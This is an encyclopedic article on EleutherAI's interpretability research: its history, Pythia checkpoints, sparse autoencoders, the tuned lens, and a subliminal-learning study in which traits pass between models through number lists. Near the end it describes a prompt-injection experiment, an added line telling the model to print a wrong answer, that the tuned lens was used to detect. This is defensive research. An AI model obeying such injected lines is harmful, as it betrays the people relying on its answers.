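# Interpretability and Eliciting Latent Knowledge at EleutherAI: Pythia, the Tuned Lens and Truth Probes

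## How did a Discord server come to produce interpretability research?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that studies large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It works mainly through a public server on Discord, a chat platform that began among video gamers. According to its website, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the server in July 2020 for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the open. Within three years, much of the group's effort had moved to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it turns input text into output text. The group's best-known results in this area are the Pythia models, which come with saved copies from throughout their training; the tuned lens, which reads a model's developing prediction layer by layer; and a series of attempts to recover what a model knows when its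 answers are false.

### From copying GPT-3 to studying models

On 3 July 2020 Leahy posted a link to a new paper in somebody else's Discord server and suggested, half as a joke, giving OpenAI a run for its money. Gao replied "this but unironically", according to EleutherAI's *FAQ*. EleutherAI's own server was first called LibreAI. Leahy already had free access to Google's TPU chips through a research programme, and at the start of 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised graphics processors (GPUs) as well. EleutherAI (2021) described the terms: no payment in either direction, public thanks to CoreWeave, a smaller "distilled" version of the planned model, and weights that anyone could download.

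Members went on to release a large text dataset, the Pile, and a series of models, ending in February 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest publicly available English language model. A long lull followed. Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, a company that researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and Gao went to OpenAI. The members who stayed worked mostly on projects that other groups organised, and they sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over, as EleutherAI admitted in its second retrospective.

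Stella Biderman, who had coordinated projects since 2020, spent the summer of 2022 on a plan to revive EleutherAI. She thought people came to the Discord server to watch researchers work and talk to them, so the research had to happen there again. She opened a channel for her Pythia project, persuaded two colleagues to run theirs on the server, and helped contributors find money to work part-time.

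EleutherAI turned to interpretability partly on principle, since its founders had described large models as a means to safety research from early on. By late 2022, enough other groups were releasing models that EleutherAI no longer had to, and GPT-NeoX-20B had slipped to a three-way tie for sixth place among the largest public models. So many alignment researchers had also left for Conjecture and OpenAI that, by its own account, EleutherAI was in no position to do any other kind of alignment research. Outside demand was not obvious beforehand, as the group had offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked and received no serious requests. When it released the Pythia models in December 2022, though, two papers cited them within a week.

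In early 2023 the group finally incorporated as a non-profit because, EleutherAI said in its announcement, most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit ran the institute, and Leahy and the academic Colin Raffel sat on its board.

### Channels, volunteers and money

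In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) described how the server worked just before that change. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Someone with a research question ran the first experiments alone, recruited volunteers in the general channels, and then asked for a share of the group's computing power and perhaps a project channel. Nearly all the channels were public and searchable, so newcomers could read a project's history before offering help. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that volunteers drifted away or delivered late, and that outsiders could take an idea from the chat and publish it first. Although anyone can join, the server is meant for research-level discussion, and EleutherAI still asks beginners mainly to observe.

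The early interpretability work took place in two channels. Biderman's Pythia channel dealt with how models change during training. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* calls it #interpreting-across-time in one place and #interpretability-over-time in another. The other channel was #interpreting-across-depth, where "depth" refers to a model's succession of layers. A third channel, elk, was for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its outputs cannot be trusted. Contributors to the project's software were told to announce in the channel what they were working on, so that two people would not write the same code. People outside the staff could bring ideas to a channel for community research projects.

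People did join the research through the public channels. Nora Belrose, who became head of interpretability, got involved after a friend told her about the research in the across-time channel. She resumed work on the tuned lens, which Igor Ostrovsky, Biderman and a blogger known as Nostalgebraist had begun in early 2022 and left unfinished. By the time of the retrospective, nearly a dozen people were writing papers on these subjects, and the original channel was so crowded that EleutherAI gave interpretability its own section of the server.

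EleutherAI had volunteers, but it needed donors to cover computing and salaries. CoreWeave and Google's TPU programme supplied chips, and the image-generation company Stability AI supported the revival. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* also listed Hugging Face, Lambda, Canva and the investor Nat Friedman among the new institute's funders. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, made the largest interpretability grant on the public record, $2,642,273 over four years for Belrose's research and for other researchers she would hire. From then on, paid staff did a good part of EleutherAI's interpretability research, and they did it in public.

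### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might split "unhappily" into "un", "happ" and "ily". The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the model's representation of every token. Pythia-70M, a small model with about 70 million adjustable numbers, or weights, has six layers. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that represents one token after a given layer. In Pythia-70M, the token "Paris" has one hidden state of 512 numbers after layer 2 and another after layer 3.

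Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. If one number in it is 1.0 and layer 3 adds 0.2, layer 4 receives 1.2. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" should score near the top.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to find roughly when the model began to complete that sentence correctly. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether a sentence is in French. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A French probe with an AUROC of 0.9 would rank the French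 sentence higher in nine out of ten random pairs. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Most layers also contain a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The units in the middle of this block are the model's neurons.

### A case from the community channel: sparse autoencoders

It is hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model has more features (such as an apostrophe, legal language or the letter W) than neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction, a pattern of values across many units. This can work because only a few features are active at once.

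A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network meant to recover those directions. It learns a long list of features and rebuilds a vector of the model's activations as a mixture of only a few of them. Logan Riggs gave an example in *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM* (2023). For the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w", the autoencoder rebuilt Pythia-70M's neuron activations mainly from 4 times a feature for the letter "w" plus 7 times a feature for "Let" followed by a variable name.

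In symbols, for an activation vector $x$ the autoencoder computes coefficients $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then a reconstruction $\hat{x} = M^{T}c$. Each row of $M$ is one feature. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The rows of $M$ have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the second term without making the coefficients sparser, by making its features longer and its coefficients smaller. Training requires no labels. A run took under an hour on a single GPU, which partly explains how a few people on a chat server could do this work.

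Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tried the idea before it reached the server, in an interim report from Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. In June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, then in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, opened a thread about a follow-up in EleutherAI's community projects channel, and the work moved there. Cunningham published first results that summer in *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* and invited readers to the thread. Disappointingly, the learned features on the residual stream looked no easier to interpret than the stream's raw coordinates. Cunningham traced this to the scoring. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage full of numbers, for example, so a vague description can distinguish that passage from a random one without explaining anything about individual tokens.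 When Cunningham evaluated the two kinds of passage separately, the learned features scored higher than the raw coordinates.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published the finished paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in 2023. They studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly the residual stream, and scored features with a protocol from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, which a second model uses to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, the learned features clearly beat every alternative, including random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. By layer 4 one of those decompositions had caught up, and in the last layer the learned features had little advantage. Individual scores could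 also be low. The first five features in layer 1 ranged from 0.57, for one that responds to the digit 5, to -0.11.

A description can fit a feature that plays no part in the model's behaviour, so the causal tests are stronger evidence. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and edited the residual stream to make the model answer as if the sentence had contained another name. To get the same effect, they needed to change fewer of their features than principal components, the standard statistical alternative. Removing a feature that responds to apostrophes mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected.

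The method also lost a lot of information. When the team replaced layer 2 of Pythia-70M's residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. In the MLP blocks, many features never activated. In a companion post, *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, the team said they had not found all the features.

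EleutherAI's contribution to this work was useful but fell short of running the project. Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Riggs listed it as their affiliation, but that is weak evidence of its role, because EleutherAI offers the affiliation to any volunteer on a project it organises. Sharkey was at Apollo Research, a separate safety organisation. MATS, the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy supported individual authors, and OpenAI donated credits for GPT-4. EleutherAI contributed GPUs that CoreWeave had given it, comments from its staff and a place to work that anyone could join.

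Within weeks, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic used the method on a one-layer model and reported a similar result in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which Cunningham co-wrote at Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. EleutherAI later aimed to reduce the cost of describing so many features. It estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

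### The case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project that produced the scoring protocol, now thinks that models mostly do not need the untangling that all of this work assumes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In the original example, an image model seemed to spread a car detector across unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to put back together. Cammarata, who helped to find that circuit, now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. Neurons that look like jumbles have often grown outwards from one idea. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron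 "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main role, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer results. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, substituting predicted activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

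This seriously challenges the reason for using sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't go as far as the essay's title suggests. Random text is an easy comparison, and the descriptions work best for strong activations. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Goodfire's evidence also concerns neurons in MLP blocks, whereas Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the residual stream, which has no neurons and whose raw coordinates they found no more interpretable than random directions. They did also test the MLP of Pythia-70M, where the autoencoder's features scored better than the neurons. The 2023 scoring method may have underestimated how interpretable the neurons were, or newer models may have more interpretable neurons. Running Goodfire's tools on Pythia-70M would help to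 decide.

The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an answer against, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) note in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They proposed judging autoencoders on specific tasks, by comparison with feature dictionaries that researchers build from concepts they already know to be relevant.

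### What EleutherAI lists in 2026

In mid-2026 EleutherAI's website still presented two interpretability projects under their old names. *Interpreting Across Time* covered how a model's behaviour develops during training and what its trainers can do to encourage or suppress it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covered recovering what a model knows from its internal activations. The site listed Pythia and the tuned-lens software library among EleutherAI's releases. By November EleutherAI had reorganised its research page, which put "Interpretability Over Time" under science and had no heading for eliciting latent knowledge or sparse autoencoders. The closest heading to eliciting latent knowledge was "Behavioral Safety", which covered work on when a model's answer reflects what it knows and when it reflects what training has rewarded.

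## What is Pythia, and what have its checkpoints let researchers find out?

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI trained for researchers studying how models change as they train and as they get bigger. High test scores were a secondary concern. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, surveyed the existing model families and found none that combined public data, a known training order and enough checkpoints. Every Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, compared with eight for some models in the open BLOOM family and thirty for some in EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo family.

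### The design

The 2023 suite has eight sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. EleutherAI trained two models of each size, one on the Pile and one on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, for a total of sixteen. The parameter counts include the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. Without those matrices, the 70M model has about 19 million parameters, so Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding them when comparing sizes.

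At each training step, a model reads 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens and then adjusts its weights once. Training lasts 143,000 steps:

$$143{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, slightly more than each model is trained on, so the standard models' training leaves some of it out. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so training on it takes about one and a half passes through the data.

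The first checkpoint holds the random weights from before training (step 0). Ten more follow at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The other 143 come every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The first version of the suite lacked the early checkpoints and used training settings that differed slightly between model sizes. EleutherAI then retrained all the models, added the early checkpoints, and replaced the old version in March 2023. The two rounds of training took 544,280 A100 GPU-hours in total, more than most university groups could get.

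All the models were trained on their version of the Pile in the same order, and EleutherAI published software that rebuilds each batch, so a researcher can look up exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. This also lets researchers test causes. Suppose a finished model associates nurses with women. To test whether something in the training data caused this, a researcher can go back to a checkpoint, edit one thing in the remaining text, repeat the rest of the training, and compare the result with the original run. Counting how often the data makes the same association would only give a correlation, and training a second model on different text would change thousands of other things at once.

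### Three case studies

Biderman and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on gendered pronouns. They repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7% of the total) for four deduplicated models (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B), replacing masculine pronouns in the text with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also tried this over the last 21% of training.

They measured the effect with two benchmarks. In an adapted version of WinoBias, the model is given a sentence about, for example, a mover and a librarian, and chooses "him" or "her" to refer to the librarian. The edited models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often at every size, and the 6.9B model went from mostly choosing stereotyped pronouns to mostly choosing the opposite ones. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyping sentence than to a less stereotyped version. Bias also fell on this benchmark,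 most clearly in the larger models. The edited models scored nearly as well as the originals on a general language test.

Since only the pronouns differed, this is good evidence that a small, late part of the training data can change such behaviour. Changing the pronouns is less convincing as a way to make models fairer, because CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training and the team could not tell whether the model or the benchmark was responsible.

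The memorisation study tested a hunch. Several members of the team expected a model to memorise best what it had read last, because it had had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If position makes no difference, the number $k$ of memorised sequences in each group of 512 should follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for events that occur independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$:

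$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The counts for the 12B models fitted a Poisson distribution very well, so developers can't protect private text by putting it at the start or end of training. Biderman and colleagues still suggested putting it at the start, so that developers could notice memorisation before the run was over. Their evidence that placement doesn't matter is a plot comparing all the counts with a Poisson distribution. A large trend over training would show up there, but a slight one might not.

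In the last case study, the team asked when the frequency of a term in the training data begins to affect accuracy. They gave models multiplication problems, each preceded by four worked examples, and counted how often the first number in each problem had appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of these numbers and the least common tenth.

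| Training step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The paper's introduction describes a sharp change after step 65,000 in models of 2.8B and above. The change looks more gradual in the numbers, with a wide gap already at step 39,000. The small models show little effect, mostly because they can hardly multiply. On trivia questions, too, accuracy rose with the frequency of the relevant names mainly in the larger models. Unlike the pronoun study, this one did not edit any data, so it can't separate frequency from difficulty. For example, the number 10 is both common in text and easy to multiply by.

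### What models learn first

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) used Pythia's early checkpoints to test whether models learn simple statistics of text before complicated ones. They generated two kinds of nonsense from the Pile's statistics. In unigram text, each token appears as often as it does in the Pile, but in random order. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that has learned just these statistics should predict the nonsense well, while a model that has also learned the structure of real sentences should do worse.

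Pythia's prediction error on both unigram and bigram nonsense text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on unigram text. The error then rose until about step 1,000, as the models came to predict more structure than the text had, before falling again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from earlier in the same passage. In the 12B model, later checkpoints did predict tokens further into a nonsense passage better than tokens near its start. The timing fits this explanation less well for bigram text, where this improvement appeared only after step 8,000, well after the error had begun to fall again.

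The curves hardly changed when the team used models trained with other random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run). The pattern has also appeared outside Pythia. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study in which five small GPT-2 models matched single-token frequencies first and longer sequences later.

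*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the circuits behind particular skills. A circuit is the smallest set of components that can carry out a task. Most of the components of interest were attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To check a circuit, the team replaced the activations in the rest of the model with those from a sentence in which Mary gave the drink. If the model still answered "Mary", the circuit was enough to produce the answer.

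Researchers searched for circuits at each checkpoint in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text, emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most of the models. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned the John and Mary task more slowly than the mid-sized models.

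Individual heads sometimes changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and performance held steady. Tigges and colleagues then broke the John and Mary circuit into three steps and measured how much each mattered as training went on. All three remained important in every model they tested from 160M up. A claim that a head performs a certain function may therefore hold for only part of training, while a description of the circuit's steps can hold for longer. The team traced this for only one simple task, though, and warned that harder tasks might allow several different solutions.

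### Repeating the training run

The original suite had only one training run for each size and dataset, so a surprising result could have been due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, and the 14M and 31M sizes that EleutherAI had added after the first paper. Each new run had a different seed, which changed both the starting weights and how the data was batched. The 45 runs produced about 7,000 new checkpoints.

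Most runs followed a similar course. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 at all sizes. Probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, improved quickly until about step 10,000 and then levelled off. But runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers to some questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between runs reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, possibly because the models were all making the same mistakes, and then settled at about 0.5. A single Pythia run is therefore a more reliable guide to the general course of learning than to the answer a model will give to a particular question.

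Two of the ten 410M runs had sudden jumps in training error and drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found signs of trouble in the statistics of the weights well before the accuracy fell. This isn't yet a practical warning system, because predicting a run's final performance took data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The study also casts some doubt on the pronoun experiment's benchmarks, because gender bias scores varied widely between seeds, which the team attributed more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models.

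### A study from 2026

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used these extra runs to study subliminal learning. Researchers had found that if a "teacher" model that prefers a certain animal writes lists of numbers, a "student" model trained on those lists can pick up the preference, even though the lists never mention any animal. Earlier work had suggested that the two models needed to start from the same random weights.

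To test this, the team paired teacher and student Pythia-160M models that shared starting weights, data order, both or neither. The team counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, whose teacher had no implanted preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
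| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights clearly helped, but the effect also occurred without them more often than chance would explain. The gains in the last two rows are mostly small, and the strongest transfers between different models often needed so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text.

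The checkpoints also let Tang and colleagues study how transfer depends on the stage of training, which they could not have done with finished models alone. When they paired teachers and students from different points in the same training run, transfer was strong only if both came from late in training. The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one developed separately. Pythia-160M at step 85,000, for instance, was better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one. In a second set-up, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, the ability to transmit appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire between steps 2,000 and 4,000. These results come mainly from small models and harmless preferences, so they provide little evidence of how easily worse traits would spread between commercial systems.

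The team also found a fault in the PolyPythias release. Some additional models were supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but did not actually differ in them. The team trained replacements, and the fault does not affect the 45 main runs.

Tang was an independent researcher and Anand was at the University of Cincinnati. They did the work through an EleutherAI summer programme. It is a fair example of how open checkpoints help people outside large laboratories, because the three could compare stages of training across many models while training only a few themselves.

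### How much researchers use it

Pythia remains in regular use more than three years after the paper. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used five of the models because their tokenizer and training data are public, which made it possible to count exactly how often each token appeared in training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints to track how features appear and disappear. In November 2026, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* compared pairs of models with different seeds at 29 checkpoints, and *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. EleutherAI's own researchers used Pythia to compare the layer at which a prediction settles with the training step at which the model learns it, and later to build the quirky models for their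 work on truth probes.

UPDF AI's page for the Pythia paper lists 1,679 citations, but this is an aggregator's undated count and only a rough guide. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the approach as one of six research orientations, under the name "Interpretability Across Time". That is nearly the name of EleutherAI's old project, and Biderman was a senior adviser on the survey, so this recognition is not really independent.

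### Limits and later releases

Pythia's models were never strong, and they are now far behind newer ones. Biderman and colleagues found them about level with OPT and BLOOM, open models from 2022. In PolyPythias, models with up to 410M parameters scored no better than guessing on four of the eight multiple-choice tests. Researchers can't use such models to study how advanced reasoning develops. Pythia's models are also all base models, which only continue text. Its checkpoints stop before post-training, the further training companies use to teach their own base models to follow instructions or reason at length.

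Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, largely addresses both problems. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes 7B and 32B models released with their intermediate checkpoints, data and code, including those for post-training. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage alone, about twenty times as many as Pythia. The best 32B reasoning model scored 96.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, about the same as the similarly sized Qwen 3. Researchers can now investigate whether a behaviour came from the original text or from a later stage. The paper also lists Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open families, and the last two include models with 70B parameters.

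Pythia is still better than Olmo 3 for some experiments. Olmo 3 has two sizes, 7B and 32B, while Pythia has eight, and the two Olmo 3 sizes were not trained in quite the same way. Olmo 3 also cost much more to train, about $2.75 million for the first 32B reasoning model by the team's estimate, so repeat runs with new seeds are unlikely. PolyPythias varies the seed only for models of up to 410M parameters. The DataDecide models that Tang and colleagues used include 1B models trained with different seeds and different data.

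The Pile has become a problem because it included Books3, a large collection of pirated books that a Danish rights group had taken down from its main host in 2023. This matters more for Pythia than for most models, because experiments on its training data require the exact text. Tang and colleagues cite a version called *Pile Uncopyrighted*, but a trimmed dataset can't reproduce the original batches. Olmo 3's openness doesn't solve this either, since much of its data comes from web crawls, and developers can publish text without having permission to use it. EleutherAI and its partners responded more directly in 2025 with the Common Pile, a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text.

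## How does the tuned lens read a model's prediction layer by layer?

The tuned lens traces a prediction through the layers of a trained model by estimating what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. It improves on the logit lens, which Nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding only to the last hidden state. The logit lens applies it to an earlier one. Each layer $\ell$ adds an update $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ to the residual stream, so the model's final scores (its "logits") equal

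$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step just before it. The sum contains everything that the remaining layers will add. The logit lens leaves it out:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training, and it worked surprisingly well on GPT-2. Nostalgebraist found that the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction and the early guesses were often wrong but sensible. For example, after the words "model with 175", GPT-2's earlier layers favoured "million", while its last layers predicted a comma.

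The logit lens worked much less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, even a modified logit lens that kept the model's last layer produced nothing sensible before layer 21.

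The logit lens is also biased toward some tokens, systematically giving them more probability than the final layer does. To measure this bias, the team averaged the lens's predictions and the final layer's predictions over a large sample of text, then compared the two averages. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By comparison, the average final-layer predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, a model about 75 times its size, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

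### Adding a translator

Belrose and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The later layers' updates may not average to zero, so dropping them can remove a constant that the unembedding relies on. Layers may also represent the same information along different directions. For instance, layer 4 of Pythia-12B introduces two dimensions with enormous values, which dominate the statistics of later layers.

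The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The constant $b_\ell$ represents the average missing update, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts layer $\ell$'s directions into those the unembedding uses. Together they form the "translator" for that layer. The model's weights, including the unembedding, stay frozen.

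Here is a constructed example with a vocabulary of two words and no LayerNorm. The unembedding reads the score for "cat" from the first axis and the score for "dog" from the second. An early hidden state is $(0, 2)$, so the logit lens gives "dog" a probability of $e^2/(e^0+e^2) \approx 0.88$. But suppose this layer stores cats on the second axis and dogs on the first, and later layers swap them. A translator that swaps the axes,

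$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

turns the state into $(2, 0)$, and the reading becomes "cat" with a probability of 0.88.

In practice nobody knows the right translator in advance, so the team trained one for each layer to match the model's final prediction. If $p$ is the final distribution and $q$ is the lens's, training minimises the average of

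$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

over many positions in ordinary text. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when the lens gives little probability to tokens that the model considers likely. If the toy model's final prediction is "cat" at 0.88, the logit lens is 2.2 bits away and the translated reading is 0 bits away. Each translator began as the identity, which makes it equal to the logit lens, and then trained for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens in total. A full set took under an hour on eight GPUs.

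The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction, so training doesn't reward it for finding correct answers that the model misses. Suppose a model predicts that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe trained on correct answers would score better by finding "Canberra" in the hidden states, even if it had to piece the answer together from clues that the model doesn't use. The same answer would make the tuned lens score worse, because its target is "Sydney". Training does reward the lens for guessing ahead, however. If a hidden state at layer 5 contains good clues to an answer that the model works out only at layer 20, the lens scores better by giving that answer at layer 5.

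### Does the lens use what the model uses?

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on every family of models the team tested, and much less bias. But a probe can predict well from features that the model itself doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in the hidden state that the lens depends on most.

The method takes a direction, replaces each hidden state's component along it with the average over the dataset, and measures how much the lens's output changes. It searches for the direction with the largest effect, then repeatedly for the most influential direction at right angles to all the previous ones. The team then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89,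 and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

This is good evidence against the worry about irrelevant features. It doesn't rule out that the lens predicts an answer before the model has computed it, because the feature that makes this possible is often one the model will later use to compute the answer. Erasing that feature would then change both outputs.

The team also tested whether erasing information changes the lens's output and the model's output in the same way, for example by making "dog" more likely in both. In Pythia-160M, the tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer, and the agreement improved towards the end of the network.

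### Finetuned models, prompt injections and hard examples

A translator trained on a base model still works after finetuning. Belrose and colleagues applied LLaMA 13B's translators to Vicuna 13B, a chat model finetuned from it. On a dataset of conversations, these translators did about as well as ones trained on Vicuna. On general web text, their predictions were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output. Researchers can therefore use one lens to compare a model before and after finetuning.

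Another experiment used the lens to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker adds text telling the model to ignore its instructions. The team gave Pythia-12B multiple-choice questions, with or without an added line telling it to print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each possible answer at every layer and gave these trajectories to an outlier detector trained only on normal prompts. A simpler baseline measured how far one hidden state from the middle of the model was from those from normal prompts.

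| Task | Tuned lens AUROC | Logit lens AUROC | Baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

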